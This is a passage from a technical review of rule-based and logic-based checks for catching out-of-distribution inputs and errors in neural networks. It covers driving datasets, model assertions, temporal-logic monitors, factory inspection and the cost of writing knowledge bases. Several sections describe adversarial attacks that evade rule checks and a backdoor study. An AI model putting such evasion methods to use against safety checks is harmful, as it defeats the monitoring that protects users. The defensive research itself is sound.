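However, this filter checks the rules against the dataset's labels, not against real traffic. One surviving rule is that a red traffic light can't be amber, but British lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. The annotators evidently never gave one light both labels. A network that read the lights correctly would break the rule each time a light was about to turn green. Another surviving rule is that a cyclist can't brake. The dataset's definition of braking mentions lit brake lights, so this rule makes sense only as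 a labelling convention.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks on the labels alone. Over 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule, regardless of the confidence threshold for counting a label as present. All six sometimes labeled the same light both red and green.

The 90% figure probably exaggerates how often the networks' labels contradicted each other. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, those requiring an agent and a location. The share of invalid predictions also reached 99% at the highest confidence threshold, where the fewest labels count. Many of the violations may therefore come from boxes with few or no labels.

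Even so, these rules would make a poor OOD detector for these networks. A detector that rejected every box that broke a rule would reject over 90% of ordinary boxes. By the two-outcome formula, its AUROC could not exceed 55% even if it caught every OOD input.

Adding the rules to training did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. The researchers tried three penalties based on degrees of truth. Suppose the rule is "if it is moving, it is a car", and a network gives "moving" a confidence of 0.7 and "car" 0.1. The Gödel version takes the larger of 1 − 0.7 and 0.1, so the rule is true to degree 0.3. The Łukasiewicz version adds the two values, giving 0.4. With the best of the three penalties, every network became slightly more accurate.

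A solver that corrected the output afterwards did guarantee valid predictions. It made all six networks less accurate when it changed as few labels as possible, but not when it took each label's reliability into account. Accuracy was measured by f-mAP, which rates how well the predicted boxes and labels match the human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. The best network scored 30.78 without rules, 31.78 with a penalty and 31.81 with both penalty and correction.

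Rules help more when labels are scarce. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024), the Gödel penalty raised f-mAP from 26.81 to 30.76 when the network trained on a fifth of the labels. With all the labels, the best penalty added only 1.03 points and the other two slightly lowered the score. The researchers had to redesign the computation because the usual implementation could handle at most 40 of the 243 rules on their graphics card.

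The rules have also helped find human mistakes. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, adapted them into 251 rules for a larger American dataset and checked the annotators' labels against them. After four rounds of checking and revision, no violations remained, and the annotators had corrected 6,276 annotations of tubes (a tube is the series of boxes that follows one object). The dataset has about 54,000 tubes. The 251 rules include the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, which Giunchiglia and colleagues had to drop because some of the Oxford labels broke it. When labels are wrong, correcting them seems better than discarding a true rule.

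Khan and colleagues also measured how much worse networks perform on unfamiliar roads. On the American footage, a network trained on Oxford roads scored 5.3 for detecting agents, while one trained on American roads scored 15.4. Comparing how often the two networks break the rules would be a good test of whether violations reveal OOD inputs.

### Objects that vanish and return

Some mistakes are visible only over time. If a detector finds a car in one frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third, its output for each frame may look plausible by itself. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, catch such mistakes with short Python functions called model assertions. An assertion examines a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is 0 if it finds no problem and higher for more serious problems.

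To detect flickering, the software gives each new box an identifier that lasts as long as the box does. The assertion raises an alarm if the object disappears and returns within a set time. The heart-rhythm assertion similarly flags a classification that changes and changes back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

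The researchers took their ideas for assertions from their own work on video and from contacts at a self-driving car company, a laboratory that studies television news, and medical research groups. They counted the lines of code for each assertion, including helper functions, and checked 50 random alarms by hand. Precision is the share of these alarms in which the model's output was wrong.

| Assertion | What triggers an alarm | Lines of code | Precision |
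|---|---|---|---|
| News | a person's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 39 | 100% |
| ECG | the heart rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| Flicker | a vehicle vanishes and soon returns | 60 | 96% |
| Appear | a vehicle appears only briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| Agree | the camera and the laser scanner disagree about a vehicle | 28 | 98% |

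These are good results for so little code, but 50 alarms is a small sample. An assertion with a true precision of 94% would still be right on all 50 about 5% of the time. The news footage came from segments that the laboratory already knew to be problematic, so precision may be lower on ordinary broadcasts. Precision also doesn't count errors that trigger no alarm.

The less precise assertions, flicker and appear, depend on matching boxes between frames. All their remaining false alarms came from errors in the matching step, not the detector. Every sampled alarm from the first four assertions in the table therefore came from a software error rather than a rare but legitimate event.

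Assertions can also catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Kang and colleagues found that some of the errors caught by their video assertions had confidence scores in the 94th percentile of all boxes. A method that flags low-confidence outputs, such as MSP, would not have caught them.

An assertion does not show why the model was wrong. Kang and colleagues list several possible causes, including training on still images and then running on video, gaps in the training data (no snow-covered cars, for instance) and noisy inputs. The first two are close to what OOD detection is meant to find. Their street-video detector had been trained on still photographs. When they retrained it on 1,000 video frames with automatically corrected labels, its accuracy (mean average precision) rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. This suggests that many of the original mistakes came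 from unfamiliar footage, although more training might also have helped on familiar footage.

### Formulas about space and time

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "within one second" to ordinary logic, so a rule can cover a whole video. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) combines temporal logic with a logic of regions to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One requirement in the paper is that the perception system must classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

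They motivate this rule with the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. Other rules concern space. For example, every three-dimensional box should contain at least one point from the laser scanner, and objects should not jump across the image between frames. Neither check needs human labels.

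In a clip from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector labels the same person "cyclist" in one frame and "pedestrian" in the next, which breaks the rule that an object's class can't change. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart, and nobody can get off a bicycle that quickly, so the detector almost certainly made an error. But a cyclist who really dismounts would also break the rule. An engineer could add an exception for changes from cyclist to pedestrian that last for several seconds.

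The STPL monitor works on recordings. Checking arbitrary formulas can take too long, so the researchers identify a restricted set that they can check in polynomial time. They also used STPL to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a monitor that works on live data. Supplying the rules may be harder than running them. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which uses language models to translate driving law into temporal logic, reports that earlier researchers found 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to automated vehicles and formalised six of them by hand.

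### Common-sense checks on descriptions

Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitors check descriptions of scenes against general knowledge. Given "a mailbox is crossing the street", a monitor looks up the terms in a graph of everyday facts such as ConceptNet, so nobody has to write a rule about mailboxes for the particular car. Crossing a street requires the ability to move, and a mailbox can't move by itself, so the monitor labels the description unreasonable and gives this as the reason.

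General facts have exceptions, though. If two workers are carrying the mailbox across the street, the description is accurate and the alarm is false. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that no store of everyday facts, however large, is enough for robust behaviour, because a system also has to apply the right facts at the right time. Here the monitor would need to take account of the workers and apply the fact that people can carry things, so adding facts about mailboxes won't help if the description leaves the workers out.

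### Missing and misplaced parts

Factory inspectors distinguish structural anomalies, such as scratches and broken parts, from logical anomalies, in which every part present looks normal but a part is missing, misplaced or in the wrong combination. A detector that compares small image patches with normal ones easily misses logical anomalies, because every patch may match a normal one.

Jin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicAD*, have a vision-language model describe the product in words. The prompt tells the model what to inspect, and another model crops the relevant regions. The system generates three descriptions, discards outliers and keeps one of the rest. A language model then translates it into logic. For a packed breakfast box, the result might include:

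left(nectarine, 1), left(apple, 1)

Someone must also state what is normal for each product. In the researchers' example, the left side should hold two tangerines and either an apple or a nectarine, but not both. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, checks whether the description contradicts these norms. If it does, the system labels the image abnormal and looks for the smallest part of the description that causes the contradiction. Here it would report the two facts above, about the apple and the nectarine, because either fruit would be acceptable without the other.

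The system supplements the norms with the assumption that the number of any part the description doesn't mention is zero, so a missing tangerine contradicts the norm. Another axiom rules out any object on the left that the norms don't mention. If the description includes a bug, the prover can therefore reject the image even though nobody wrote a rule about bugs. Unlike the traffic-sign detectors, a vision-language model can name something its users never anticipated, but if it leaves the bug out of its description, the image passes.

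Jin and colleagues tested LogicAD on MVTec LOCO AD, a public set of product photographs with logical anomalies. LogicAD uses one normal image per product. The table compares its AUROC with that of two detectors that train on all the normal images. GCAD learns to reconstruct these images, and ComAD divides them into components and stores their features.

| Product | LogicAD | GCAD | ComAD |
|---|---|---|---|
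| Breakfast box | 93.1% | 87.0% | 94.5% |
| Juice bottle | 81.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Pushpins | 98.1% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Screw bag | 83.8% | 56.0% | 79.7% |
| Splicing connector | 73.4% | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Average | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% |

Matching GCAD with a single image is impressive, since the best earlier method that used only a few images averaged 67.9%. However, LogicAD's figures in the table come from a simpler score, not from the theorem prover. This score turns the descriptions of the normal image and the new one into vectors and measures how much they differ. The prover outputs only yes or no, and the researchers report no AUROC for it.

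The prover reaches an F1 of 83.3% and the vector score 83.7%. The vector score's figure uses the threshold that worked best on the test images, which a factory could not know in advance. The prover needs no threshold, so it may do at least as well in practice, and its decisions also come with explanations.

Most of the difficulty is in describing the picture. Without the guided prompts, the cropping and the vector comparison, the AUROC was 23.4%, far worse than guessing. GPT-4o, the vision-language model used for the main results, counted less accurately when there were more similar objects. An open model, LLaVA 1.6, reached only 76.2%, so the results depend heavily on the model, and newer ones would probably do better. Each image takes a few seconds, which could be too slow for a fast production line.

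### Finding the cause of an alarm

None of these systems can reliably distinguish an OOD input from an ordinary prediction error or a rare but legitimate event. Timing sometimes rules out a rare event, since a car can't leave the street for one frame and come back, but it doesn't show whether the detector missed the car because of unfamiliar weather or made an ordinary error.

LogicAD's explanations give a different kind of clue. An explanation that cites a bug means the picture may contain something new, while one that cites three tangerines suggests a packing error or a miscount. Someone still has to check the picture, because the vision-language model may have described a bug that isn't there. If the factory has deliberately changed the contents of the box, the description is right and the norms are out of date.

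Combining a rule check with a statistical outlier score might help separate unfamiliar inputs from prediction errors. When a rule is broken, unusual features would point to an unfamiliar input, while ordinary features would more often point to a prediction error. But a logical anomaly made of familiar parts could also have ordinary features, so this test would misclassify some OOD inputs as prediction errors. A better starting point would be to extend Kang and colleagues' manual check so that the reviewer records the cause of each sampled alarm as well as whether the model was wrong.

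## Rule checks against deliberately altered inputs

Rule checks may also help against people trying to fool a network. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network makes an error. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a stop sign "keep right" might change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, or put a few stickers on the sign. But if the colour and shape detectors still report a red octagon, the predictions break the rule that keep-right signs are blue circles. To avoid this contradiction, the attacker also has to make the colour detector report blue and the shape detector report a circle.

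An attacker who turns a speed limit of 50 into 120 has to change only the class, and so does not need to coordinate several changes.

### Rejecting contradictory predictions

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn each rule into a penalty. If a network gives A and B the confidences f_A and f_B, the penalty for the rule "if A then B" is

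f_A × (1 − f_B)

Suppose the system gives an altered speed-limit sign a score of 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.05 for "octagon". The penalty for breaking the rule that stop signs are octagons is 0.95 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.90. For an ordinary stop sign that scores 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.97 for "octagon", the penalty is about 0.03. The system adds up the penalties for all the rules and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the system rejects at most about 10% of ordinary validation images.

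If the predictions are independent, the penalty for this single rule equals 1 − Z, where Z is the total probability of the valid states, as used in semantic loss. The full score sums these penalties over the rules, so it seems to be the published score most similar to an outlier score based on Z.

An attacker could satisfy every "if A then B" rule by pushing all the network's confidences to zero. Melacci and colleagues therefore add a rule that requires the network to choose a main class, and they give this rule ten times the weight of the others.

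Their clearest results come from photographs of seven kinds of animal. One network predicts 33 labels, including general ones such as "mammal", and the rules include "anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird". The table gives the accuracy on the seven animals. Rejecting an image counts as correct if someone altered it and as an error otherwise. Neural rejection, the comparison method, uses no rules and rejects images whose features are far from those of the training data.

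| Images | Plain network | With rule check | With neural rejection | Rules in training and rule check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.6% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 93.2% |
| Attack through a substitute network, rules unknown | 51.2% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| Attack with full access, using the rules | 25.6% | 39.3% | 37.3% | 60.7% |
| APGD-CE with full access, ignoring the rules | 21.9% | 36.8% | 38.3% | 66.6% |
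| APGD-T with full access, ignoring the rules | 12.9% | 90.0% | 87.3% | 97.3% |

In the substitute attack, the attacker can't see inside the target network and has to design the alterations on a similar one. The rule check blocks most of these attacks, but neural rejection blocks slightly more and doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The rules have a clear advantage only when the network was also trained with them, and that training raises accuracy to 76.7% even without the check.

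These gains depend heavily on what the attacker knows. When the attack had full access to the network and also tried to keep the predictions consistent with the rules, the best system's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 60.7%. Part of this drop is due to the network access, which also halved the plain network's accuracy. Melacci and colleagues add that such an attack always evades the check if the alteration is large enough.

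They expect that attackers will often not know the rules, but leave open how hard the rules would be to infer. The rules for traffic signs would be easy to infer because they are published law. Someone attacking the animal classifier could also guess that cheetahs are mammals.

However, APGD-CE, a standard attack that ignores the rules, did more damage than the rule-aware attack on four of the five versions of the network with a rule check. Melacci and colleagues explain that it produces very confident errors, in which the other labels often happen to match the wrong animal. They also note that their own attack uses a simpler search. A stronger rule-aware attack would probably push accuracy below the figures in the table.

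Because the score combines many rules, the check still helped after the researchers removed the rules about mammals and birds, and after they added four false rules. It helped less on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where the rules do little more than assign each class to one of 20 groups. Attacked images often received both a wrong class and its matching group.

The scoring also makes the check look better than it is on CIFAR-100. Against the substitute attack, the check raised the accuracy of the network trained with rules from 51.6% to 60.2%. But it also raised accuracy from 60.1% to 67.0% against another attack, Square, which had no effect on that network. Many of the images the check rejected were ones the network would have misclassified without an attack, and the scoring counts these rejections as successes once someone has tried to alter the image. Much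 of the 8.6-point gain against the substitute attack may therefore have nothing to do with detecting attacks.

### Outvoting a fooled classifier

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses contradictions to correct the label instead of rejecting the image. Its pipeline, KEMLP, distinguishes 12 types of German traffic sign. It adds 18 auxiliary networks to an ordinary sign classifier, and most of them take only part of the image as input. A conventional image-processing step cuts out the border of the sign or traces the outlines of its contents. Each auxiliary network then predicts one narrow property of the sign, such as whether its border is an octagon.

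Every type of sign has two rules. For stop signs, they are "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon" and "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". Each rule has a learned weight, as in a Markov logic network, and the system effectively takes a weighted vote:

S = b ± w_main + w_1 s − w_2 (1 − t)

The main classifier contributes +w_main to S if it detects a stop sign and −w_main otherwise, and b is a constant. Two separate networks detect octagons. If the first detects one, s is 1, which counts in favour of a stop sign. If the second detects one, t is 1, and if it detects none, w_2 counts against a stop sign. The system classifies the sign as a stop sign if S is above zero.

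Suppose b is 0, w_main is 2 and the other two weights are 3. If stickers make the main classifier miss a stop sign but both octagon networks detect the octagon, S is −2 + 3 = 1, and the system correctly reports a stop sign. If an altered speed-limit sign causes only the main classifier to report a stop sign, S is 2 − 3 = −1, and the system correctly reports no stop sign.

Fitting these weights on ordinary photographs would give the main classifier nearly all the influence, because it almost always classifies them correctly. Gürel and colleagues therefore flip its output at random in a chosen share of the training cases. They also train the two octagon networks differently, so that one rarely detects an octagon that isn't there and the other rarely misses a real one.

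| Alteration | Main classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 4 (of 255) | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Up to 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Up to 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Up to 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Fog, not designed to fool a network | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

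The sticker result is striking, but it comes from only 40 images, with the stickers added digitally. The classifier got two right and KEMLP got 35. A classifier trained on images with adversarial patches reached 90% on the same signs without rules, and 100% inside KEMLP. The table also reports the best result over several shares of flipped answers, though a fixed share of one half still improved accuracy consistently.

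The attacks on pixel values in the table targeted only the main classifier. Some steps in KEMLP prevent an attacker from directly computing how each pixel affects the result, so the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the whole pipeline, including the rules, and attacked that. When pixel values changed by up to 8, KEMLP's accuracy was 76.2%, about three points lower than the 79.5% it reached when the substitute imitated only the main classifier. But the substitute was an ordinary classifier that saw the whole image, and a direct attack on the border and content networks might lower accuracy much further.

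Gürel and colleagues prove that rules help under certain conditions, the main one being that the networks make independent errors once we know the true sign and whether someone altered the image. Suppose there are n rules of each kind. Each auxiliary network casts its vote with probability α when the vote would be right and ε when it would be wrong. Even if the main classifier fails on every attacked image, accuracy is then at least

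1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²)

The paper prints 2n in the exponent, but the inequality used in the proof gives n, because the vote involves 2n independent networks. With n, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed minimum is 97.3% for ten rules of each kind but only 30% for one of each. The traffic-sign experiment used one of each per sign, so the theorem explains little of its good results. If an attacker can fool several auxiliary networks with the same alteration, the networks are also no longer independent, and extra rules help less.

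### Guarantees for bounded changes

The accuracies above measure how well each system withstood particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Gürel and colleagues point out that better attacks have done this to many earlier defences. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output by more than a stated amount, whatever method the attacker uses.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, build such a proof in two steps. They first use existing methods to bound how much a change to the image can alter each concept detector's probability. The second step, which is new, bounds how much those changes in probability can alter the conclusion drawn from the rules.

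Suppose a simple system multiplies the probability of "stop sign", 0.95, by that of "octagon", 0.90, and accepts the label if the product is above 0.5. If no permitted change to the input can move either probability by more than 0.1, the product is at least 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the system will still accept the label. If the limit is 0.3 instead, the product could fall to 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39, so acceptance is not guaranteed.

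For a hierarchy of primates, Yang and colleagues report certified robustness of over 50% when the attacker can target half of the detectors with a change of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. In a second test, on news about share prices, certified robustness was almost 100% with all the detectors under attack, provided the attack changed their confidence by no more than 0.5.

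The primate guarantee depends on limiting the attack to half of the detectors, which Yang and colleagues choose at random. But all the detectors look at the same image, so a real alteration reaches them all. The researchers say the rules can correct an attack only if the attacker can't fool all the detectors in a logically consistent way.

The permitted change is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3 (about 1.7), more than three times the limit. Even within the limit, proving the guarantee can be hard, because checking a Markov logic network this way is #P-hard in general. *CARE* (2022) continues this line of work, using variational inference to approximate the exact calculation.

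In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach the network to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) used four reasoning tasks to test networks combined with rules. The networks still learned the trigger. The rules blocked the attack when the chosen answer contradicted them, but not when it was consistent with them.

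### Inputs that nobody is trying to disguise

Nobody designs a natural OOD input to satisfy the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the rules are secret. The fall from 98.3% to 60.7% under a rule-aware attack therefore doesn't imply a similar fall on photographs of unfamiliar animals. But natural inputs can still satisfy the rules by accident, as the errors from APGD-CE did and some unrelated pictures did in Kirchheim and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment.

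Natural conditions can also mislead several detectors at once. KEMLP improved accuracy by 14.8 points when the contrast changed but by only 1.9 in fog, perhaps because fog obscures the sign's border and contents as well as confusing the main classifier. These are the most relevant of Gürel and colleagues' results for ordinary conditions, but they measure how well the system labels familiar signs, not whether it notices unfamiliar inputs.

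KEMLP's corrections don't work for most OOD inputs, because those inputs have no correct label to recover. A stop sign covered in stickers is still an octagon, so the auxiliary networks can use its shape to correct the label. If the input is a sofa, every sign label is wrong, and the system should flag the disagreement among its networks instead of resolving it.

Certificates don't apply here either. They cover images very close to a given one, whereas a repainted stop sign differs from the original in hundreds of pixels. They also guarantee that the output stays almost the same, but an OOD detector's output should change when someone paints a stop sign blue.

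The graded penalty looks more useful than strict rules, which caused many false alarms when the traffic-sign detectors shared a backbone. Melacci and colleagues also predict all the labels with one network, but they set the threshold on ordinary images, which limits false alarms even if the detectors are imperfect. Training detectors to rarely miss a required property, as Gürel and colleagues do, could reduce false alarms further. Melacci and colleagues tested their check only on altered images, so a natural next experiment would be to test the same network and threshold on animals that were not in the training data.

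## The cost of writing a formal knowledge base

A rule check can only use rules that somebody has written. The German traffic signs needed only a short table, but Kirchheim and colleagues chose signs, primates and fruit because knowledge about them was readily available. Their experiments therefore don't show what rules would cost in a domain where nobody has written the knowledge down. The best evidence on that comes from older projects that tried to put expert or textbook knowledge into logic. Their costs per statement differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because some statements are much more difficult than others.

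### From a fact to a working rule

To write the rule that bananas are yellow for a camera that sorts fruit, the author first has to choose a vocabulary, including a list of colours. A half-ripe banana has no correct label if the list has "yellow" and "green" but nothing between them, while neither people nor detectors will apply twelve shades consistently. Next, the author asks someone who knows the fruit which colours occur, and turns the answer into an exact statement. "Bananas are yellow" is not exact enough, because it could refer to the whole skin or to most of it, and it leaves open how to treat a peeled one.

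Rules also have exceptions. For example, unripe bananas are green, old ones are brown, and some varieties are red. Leaving out an exception causes false alarms, but adding one lets more OOD inputs through. With weighted rules, the author can leave out rare exceptions.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one person writes that citrus fruits are orange or yellow, and another writes that limes are green citrus fruits. Every lime then breaks a rule, but a test for overall consistency would miss the mistake because the knowledge base still has valid states, such as a yellow banana. To catch it, the rule writers have to use a solver to check, for each class, whether any valid state contains it.

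Finally, every concept in the rules needs a detector, with labelled images for training and more for validation. The exceptions make this step more expensive too, because once bananas can have four colours, a script can no longer derive the colour labels from the class and somebody has to label each photograph. A more accurate rule can therefore cost far more than a simple one, and much of the extra cost may be in labelling.

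### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers have long called the slow transfer of knowledge from people to formal rules the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". They usually credit the idea to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who built some of the first expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argues that experts can't simply dictate what they know, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Most of an expert's knowledge is good guesses and good practice learned from experience, and much of it is missing from textbooks.

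His remedy is to have a second person, the knowledge engineer, study how the expert handles many specific cases. The engineers who built PUFF, a program that interprets lung-function tests, used 100 cases to extract 55 if-then rules from a lung specialist. They added rules as they found them and ran the program on further cases. These runs exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the rules, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched the expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers defined a match.

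PUFF took under 50 hours of the specialist's time and under ten weeks of the engineers' time. With 40-hour weeks, that is at most 450 hours in total, or about eight hours per rule. Feigenbaum presents this as surprisingly fast. The engineers saved time by reusing the reasoning software from MYCIN, an earlier medical system.

Systems like PUFF had no detectors to train. One PUFF rule for emphysema requires, among other things, that the patient's total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value. The program could check this immediately because a machine had already measured the patient's lungs. Checking rules on X-ray images would first require a network to estimate such quantities, and someone would have to label images to train it.

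In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues still described encoding domain knowledge as "a manual and expert-intensive process", so they tested whether language models could draft the formulas.

### Which domains suit rules

A knowledge base for traffic signs is easy to write because an authority published what each sign, such as a stop sign, must look like before manufacturers made it. Packaged products and machine parts with a written specification are easy for the same reason. The author of the knowledge base can copy the rules from a document and rarely has to interview anyone.

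PUFF's domain is harder. Its emphysema rule gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.9, so even the specialist who supplied the rule didn't regard it as always true. A system that used such rules to reject inputs would need to weight them, or it would reject some ordinary patients.

Faces have hardly any rules of this kind, only tendencies, which are easier for a computer to estimate from data than for a person to state. Medical images are in between. Anatomy supplies some firm statements, such as that the heart lies on the left, but a strict rule would reject images of the rare patient whose heart lies on the right. Radiologists probably judge suspicious shadows using the sort of private knowledge that Feigenbaum had in mind.

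### Project Halo and the cost of a textbook page

Project Halo tested whether starting from textbooks, where experts have already written the knowledge down, avoids the bottleneck. Vulcan Inc. paid teams to encode science textbooks so that a computer could answer exam questions by reasoning. In the pilot, three teams of specialists in knowledge representation each encoded 70 pages of introductory college chemistry. Their systems answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly, according to *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010).

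The project estimated each team's cost at around $10,000 per page, in about 2004 US dollars. That makes roughly $700,000 per team for the 70 pages. The estimate seems to include all of each team's work, even the software that explained the answers in English, so writing the knowledge base alone would have cost less.

In the second phase, Vulcan wanted scientists to enter the knowledge themselves. They drew each concept as a diagram of parts and relations, and a tool called AURA turned the diagram into logic. The table shows the results for 44 pages of biology. The scores are for 50 new questions chosen to suit what AURA could do.

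| Author | Hours of knowledge entry | Hours per page | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist with long AURA experience | about 600 | 13.6 | 76% |
| Experienced author with a time limit | 120 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Newcomer after 20 hours of training | 120 | 2.7 | 21% |
| The same newcomer with more time | 300 | 6.8 | 60% |

Each row describes one person's work, so the exact scores don't mean much. But the newcomer's improvement from 21% to 60% suggests that much of the early time goes into learning how to state things formally. Gunning and colleagues found that experts often don't know where to begin, and called this the "blank slate problem". AURA helped by showing the textbook on screen and by supplying a library of general concepts that knowledge engineers had already built. The hours in the table don't include the time spent building that library or AURA itself.

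Spending more hours on a knowledge base did not make it complete. The biology knowledge base, which took 600 hours, scored 47% on all the new questions, including those that suited AURA less well. The chemistry one scored only 18%, partly because its author had tuned it to sample questions known in advance. No knowledge base in any subject scored above 80%, even on the sample questions. Someone writing OOD rules while looking at a fixed collection of OOD images could easily repeat the chemist's mistake.

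Vulcan later said that its contractors had cut the cost from $10,000 to $100 per page, as Xconomy reported in *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. At the newcomer's 6.8 hours per page, $100 would pay about $15 an hour, and at the experienced biologist's 13.6 hours it would pay about $7. The claim is believable if the labour is cheap, and Gunning and colleagues describe a successful trial with a team of three biologists in India. But the $100 can hardly include the cost of developing the software.

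### Cyc and the cost per statement

The largest attempt to write knowledge by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense. According to *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, the original plan was for 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, but by June 2017 Cyc had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, and it contained 21 million axioms and rules.

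The project therefore took almost three times the estimated labour but produced 84 times the estimated number of statements. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the plan allowed 2.8 hours per rule, while each statement actually took just under six minutes, probably because many of the 21 million are simple facts, which take much less thought than a general rule. The planners' more serious error was to underestimate how much knowledge common sense requires, and anyone who budgets for a rule set in an unfamiliar domain could make the same error.

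Dividing $120 million by 21 million gives $5.71 per statement, without adjusting for inflation over the 33 years of spending. This is near the top of the $2 to $6 range that Paulheim (2018), *How much is a triple?*, estimates for a hand-made statement. (A triple is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "gibbon, is a kind of, lesser ape".) For knowledge graphs that software extracts from existing sources, Paulheim estimates about 1 to 15 cents per statement. That covers the extraction, but not the work of the volunteers who wrote the Wikipedia articles that much of the content comes from.

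Project Halo shows that difficult knowledge can cost far more than $5.71 per entry. Ontoprise, one of the three pilot teams, started from scratch and wrote 345 axioms, 138 rules for explanations, and 670 concepts, relations and individual items. If its work cost $700,000, that is about $600 per entry, or about $2,000 per axiom counting only the axioms. An entry like "stop signs are red" is much closer to a simple Cyc fact than to a law of chemistry, so the lower figures are the better guide for traffic signs, though the higher ones may be better for medical rules.

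### Predicting the labour with ONTOCOM

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts together with the relations and constraints that hold between them, which makes it roughly a knowledge base in the sense used here. Simperl, Tempich and Sure (2006), in *ONTOCOM*, developed a formula for the cost of building one. Malik and Jain, in *F-ONTOCOM*, call it the most prominent model of its kind. It estimates the labour in person-months:

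PM = A × Size^α × CD_1 × CD_2 × … × CD_n

Size is the number of entities in thousands, counting concepts, relations, rules, constraints and hand-made instances. A is the effort for 1,000 entities in a normal project, which the experts who designed the model initially set to 3.12 person-months. The exponent α determines how quickly effort grows with size. Each CD is a cost driver, a multiplier that is 1 in a normal project, higher if some feature makes the work harder and lower if it makes it easier.

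For example, one driver is how complicated the concepts are. In the experts' first version, its value ranges from 0.28 for a plain list of concepts to 1.72 for an ontology with many constraints and no existing patterns to follow. With α = 0.5, an ontology of 330 entities would take 3.12 × √0.33, or about 1.8 person-months, if all the drivers were normal. With the most complicated concepts, it would take 1.8 × 1.72, or about 3.1 person-months.

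Simperl and colleagues then adjusted the formula with data from 36 real projects, which on average had 830 entities and took 5.3 months. The fitted value of α was 0.5, so an ontology four times as large takes only twice the effort. They conclude that very large ontologies are economically feasible, but concede that they had few projects with more than 1,000 entities. Some drivers had a large effect, such as complicated concepts, which multiplied the effort by up to 6.3 compared with the simplest ones, and difficult evaluation, which multiplied it by up to 4.0.

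The predictions are rough. Only three quarters of the projects were within 75% of the predicted effort, which for a prediction of four months means between one and seven months. The researchers fitted the model to these same projects, so its predictions for new ones may be less accurate. More capable teams appeared to take longer, perhaps because the academics in the sample were more experienced and spent more time on their ontologies. *ONTOCOM Revisited* (2009) presents a later recalibration.

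The formula may underestimate the effort of building a knowledge base for OOD detection, which consists mostly of constraints. It counts each constraint as one entity, just like a concept, although experts who reviewed the model said that constraints and relations take more effort. The formula also leaves out the work of training concept detectors, because an ordinary ontology doesn't need them.

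### An illustration with 1,000 classes

The following numbers rest on assumptions invented for illustration, except where they come from ONTOCOM. Suppose it takes three minutes to fill in each entry in a table of classes and attributes. The 43 traffic signs, with two attributes each, need 86 entries, which take a little over four hours. A system with 1,000 classes and ten attributes needs 10,000 entries, which take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

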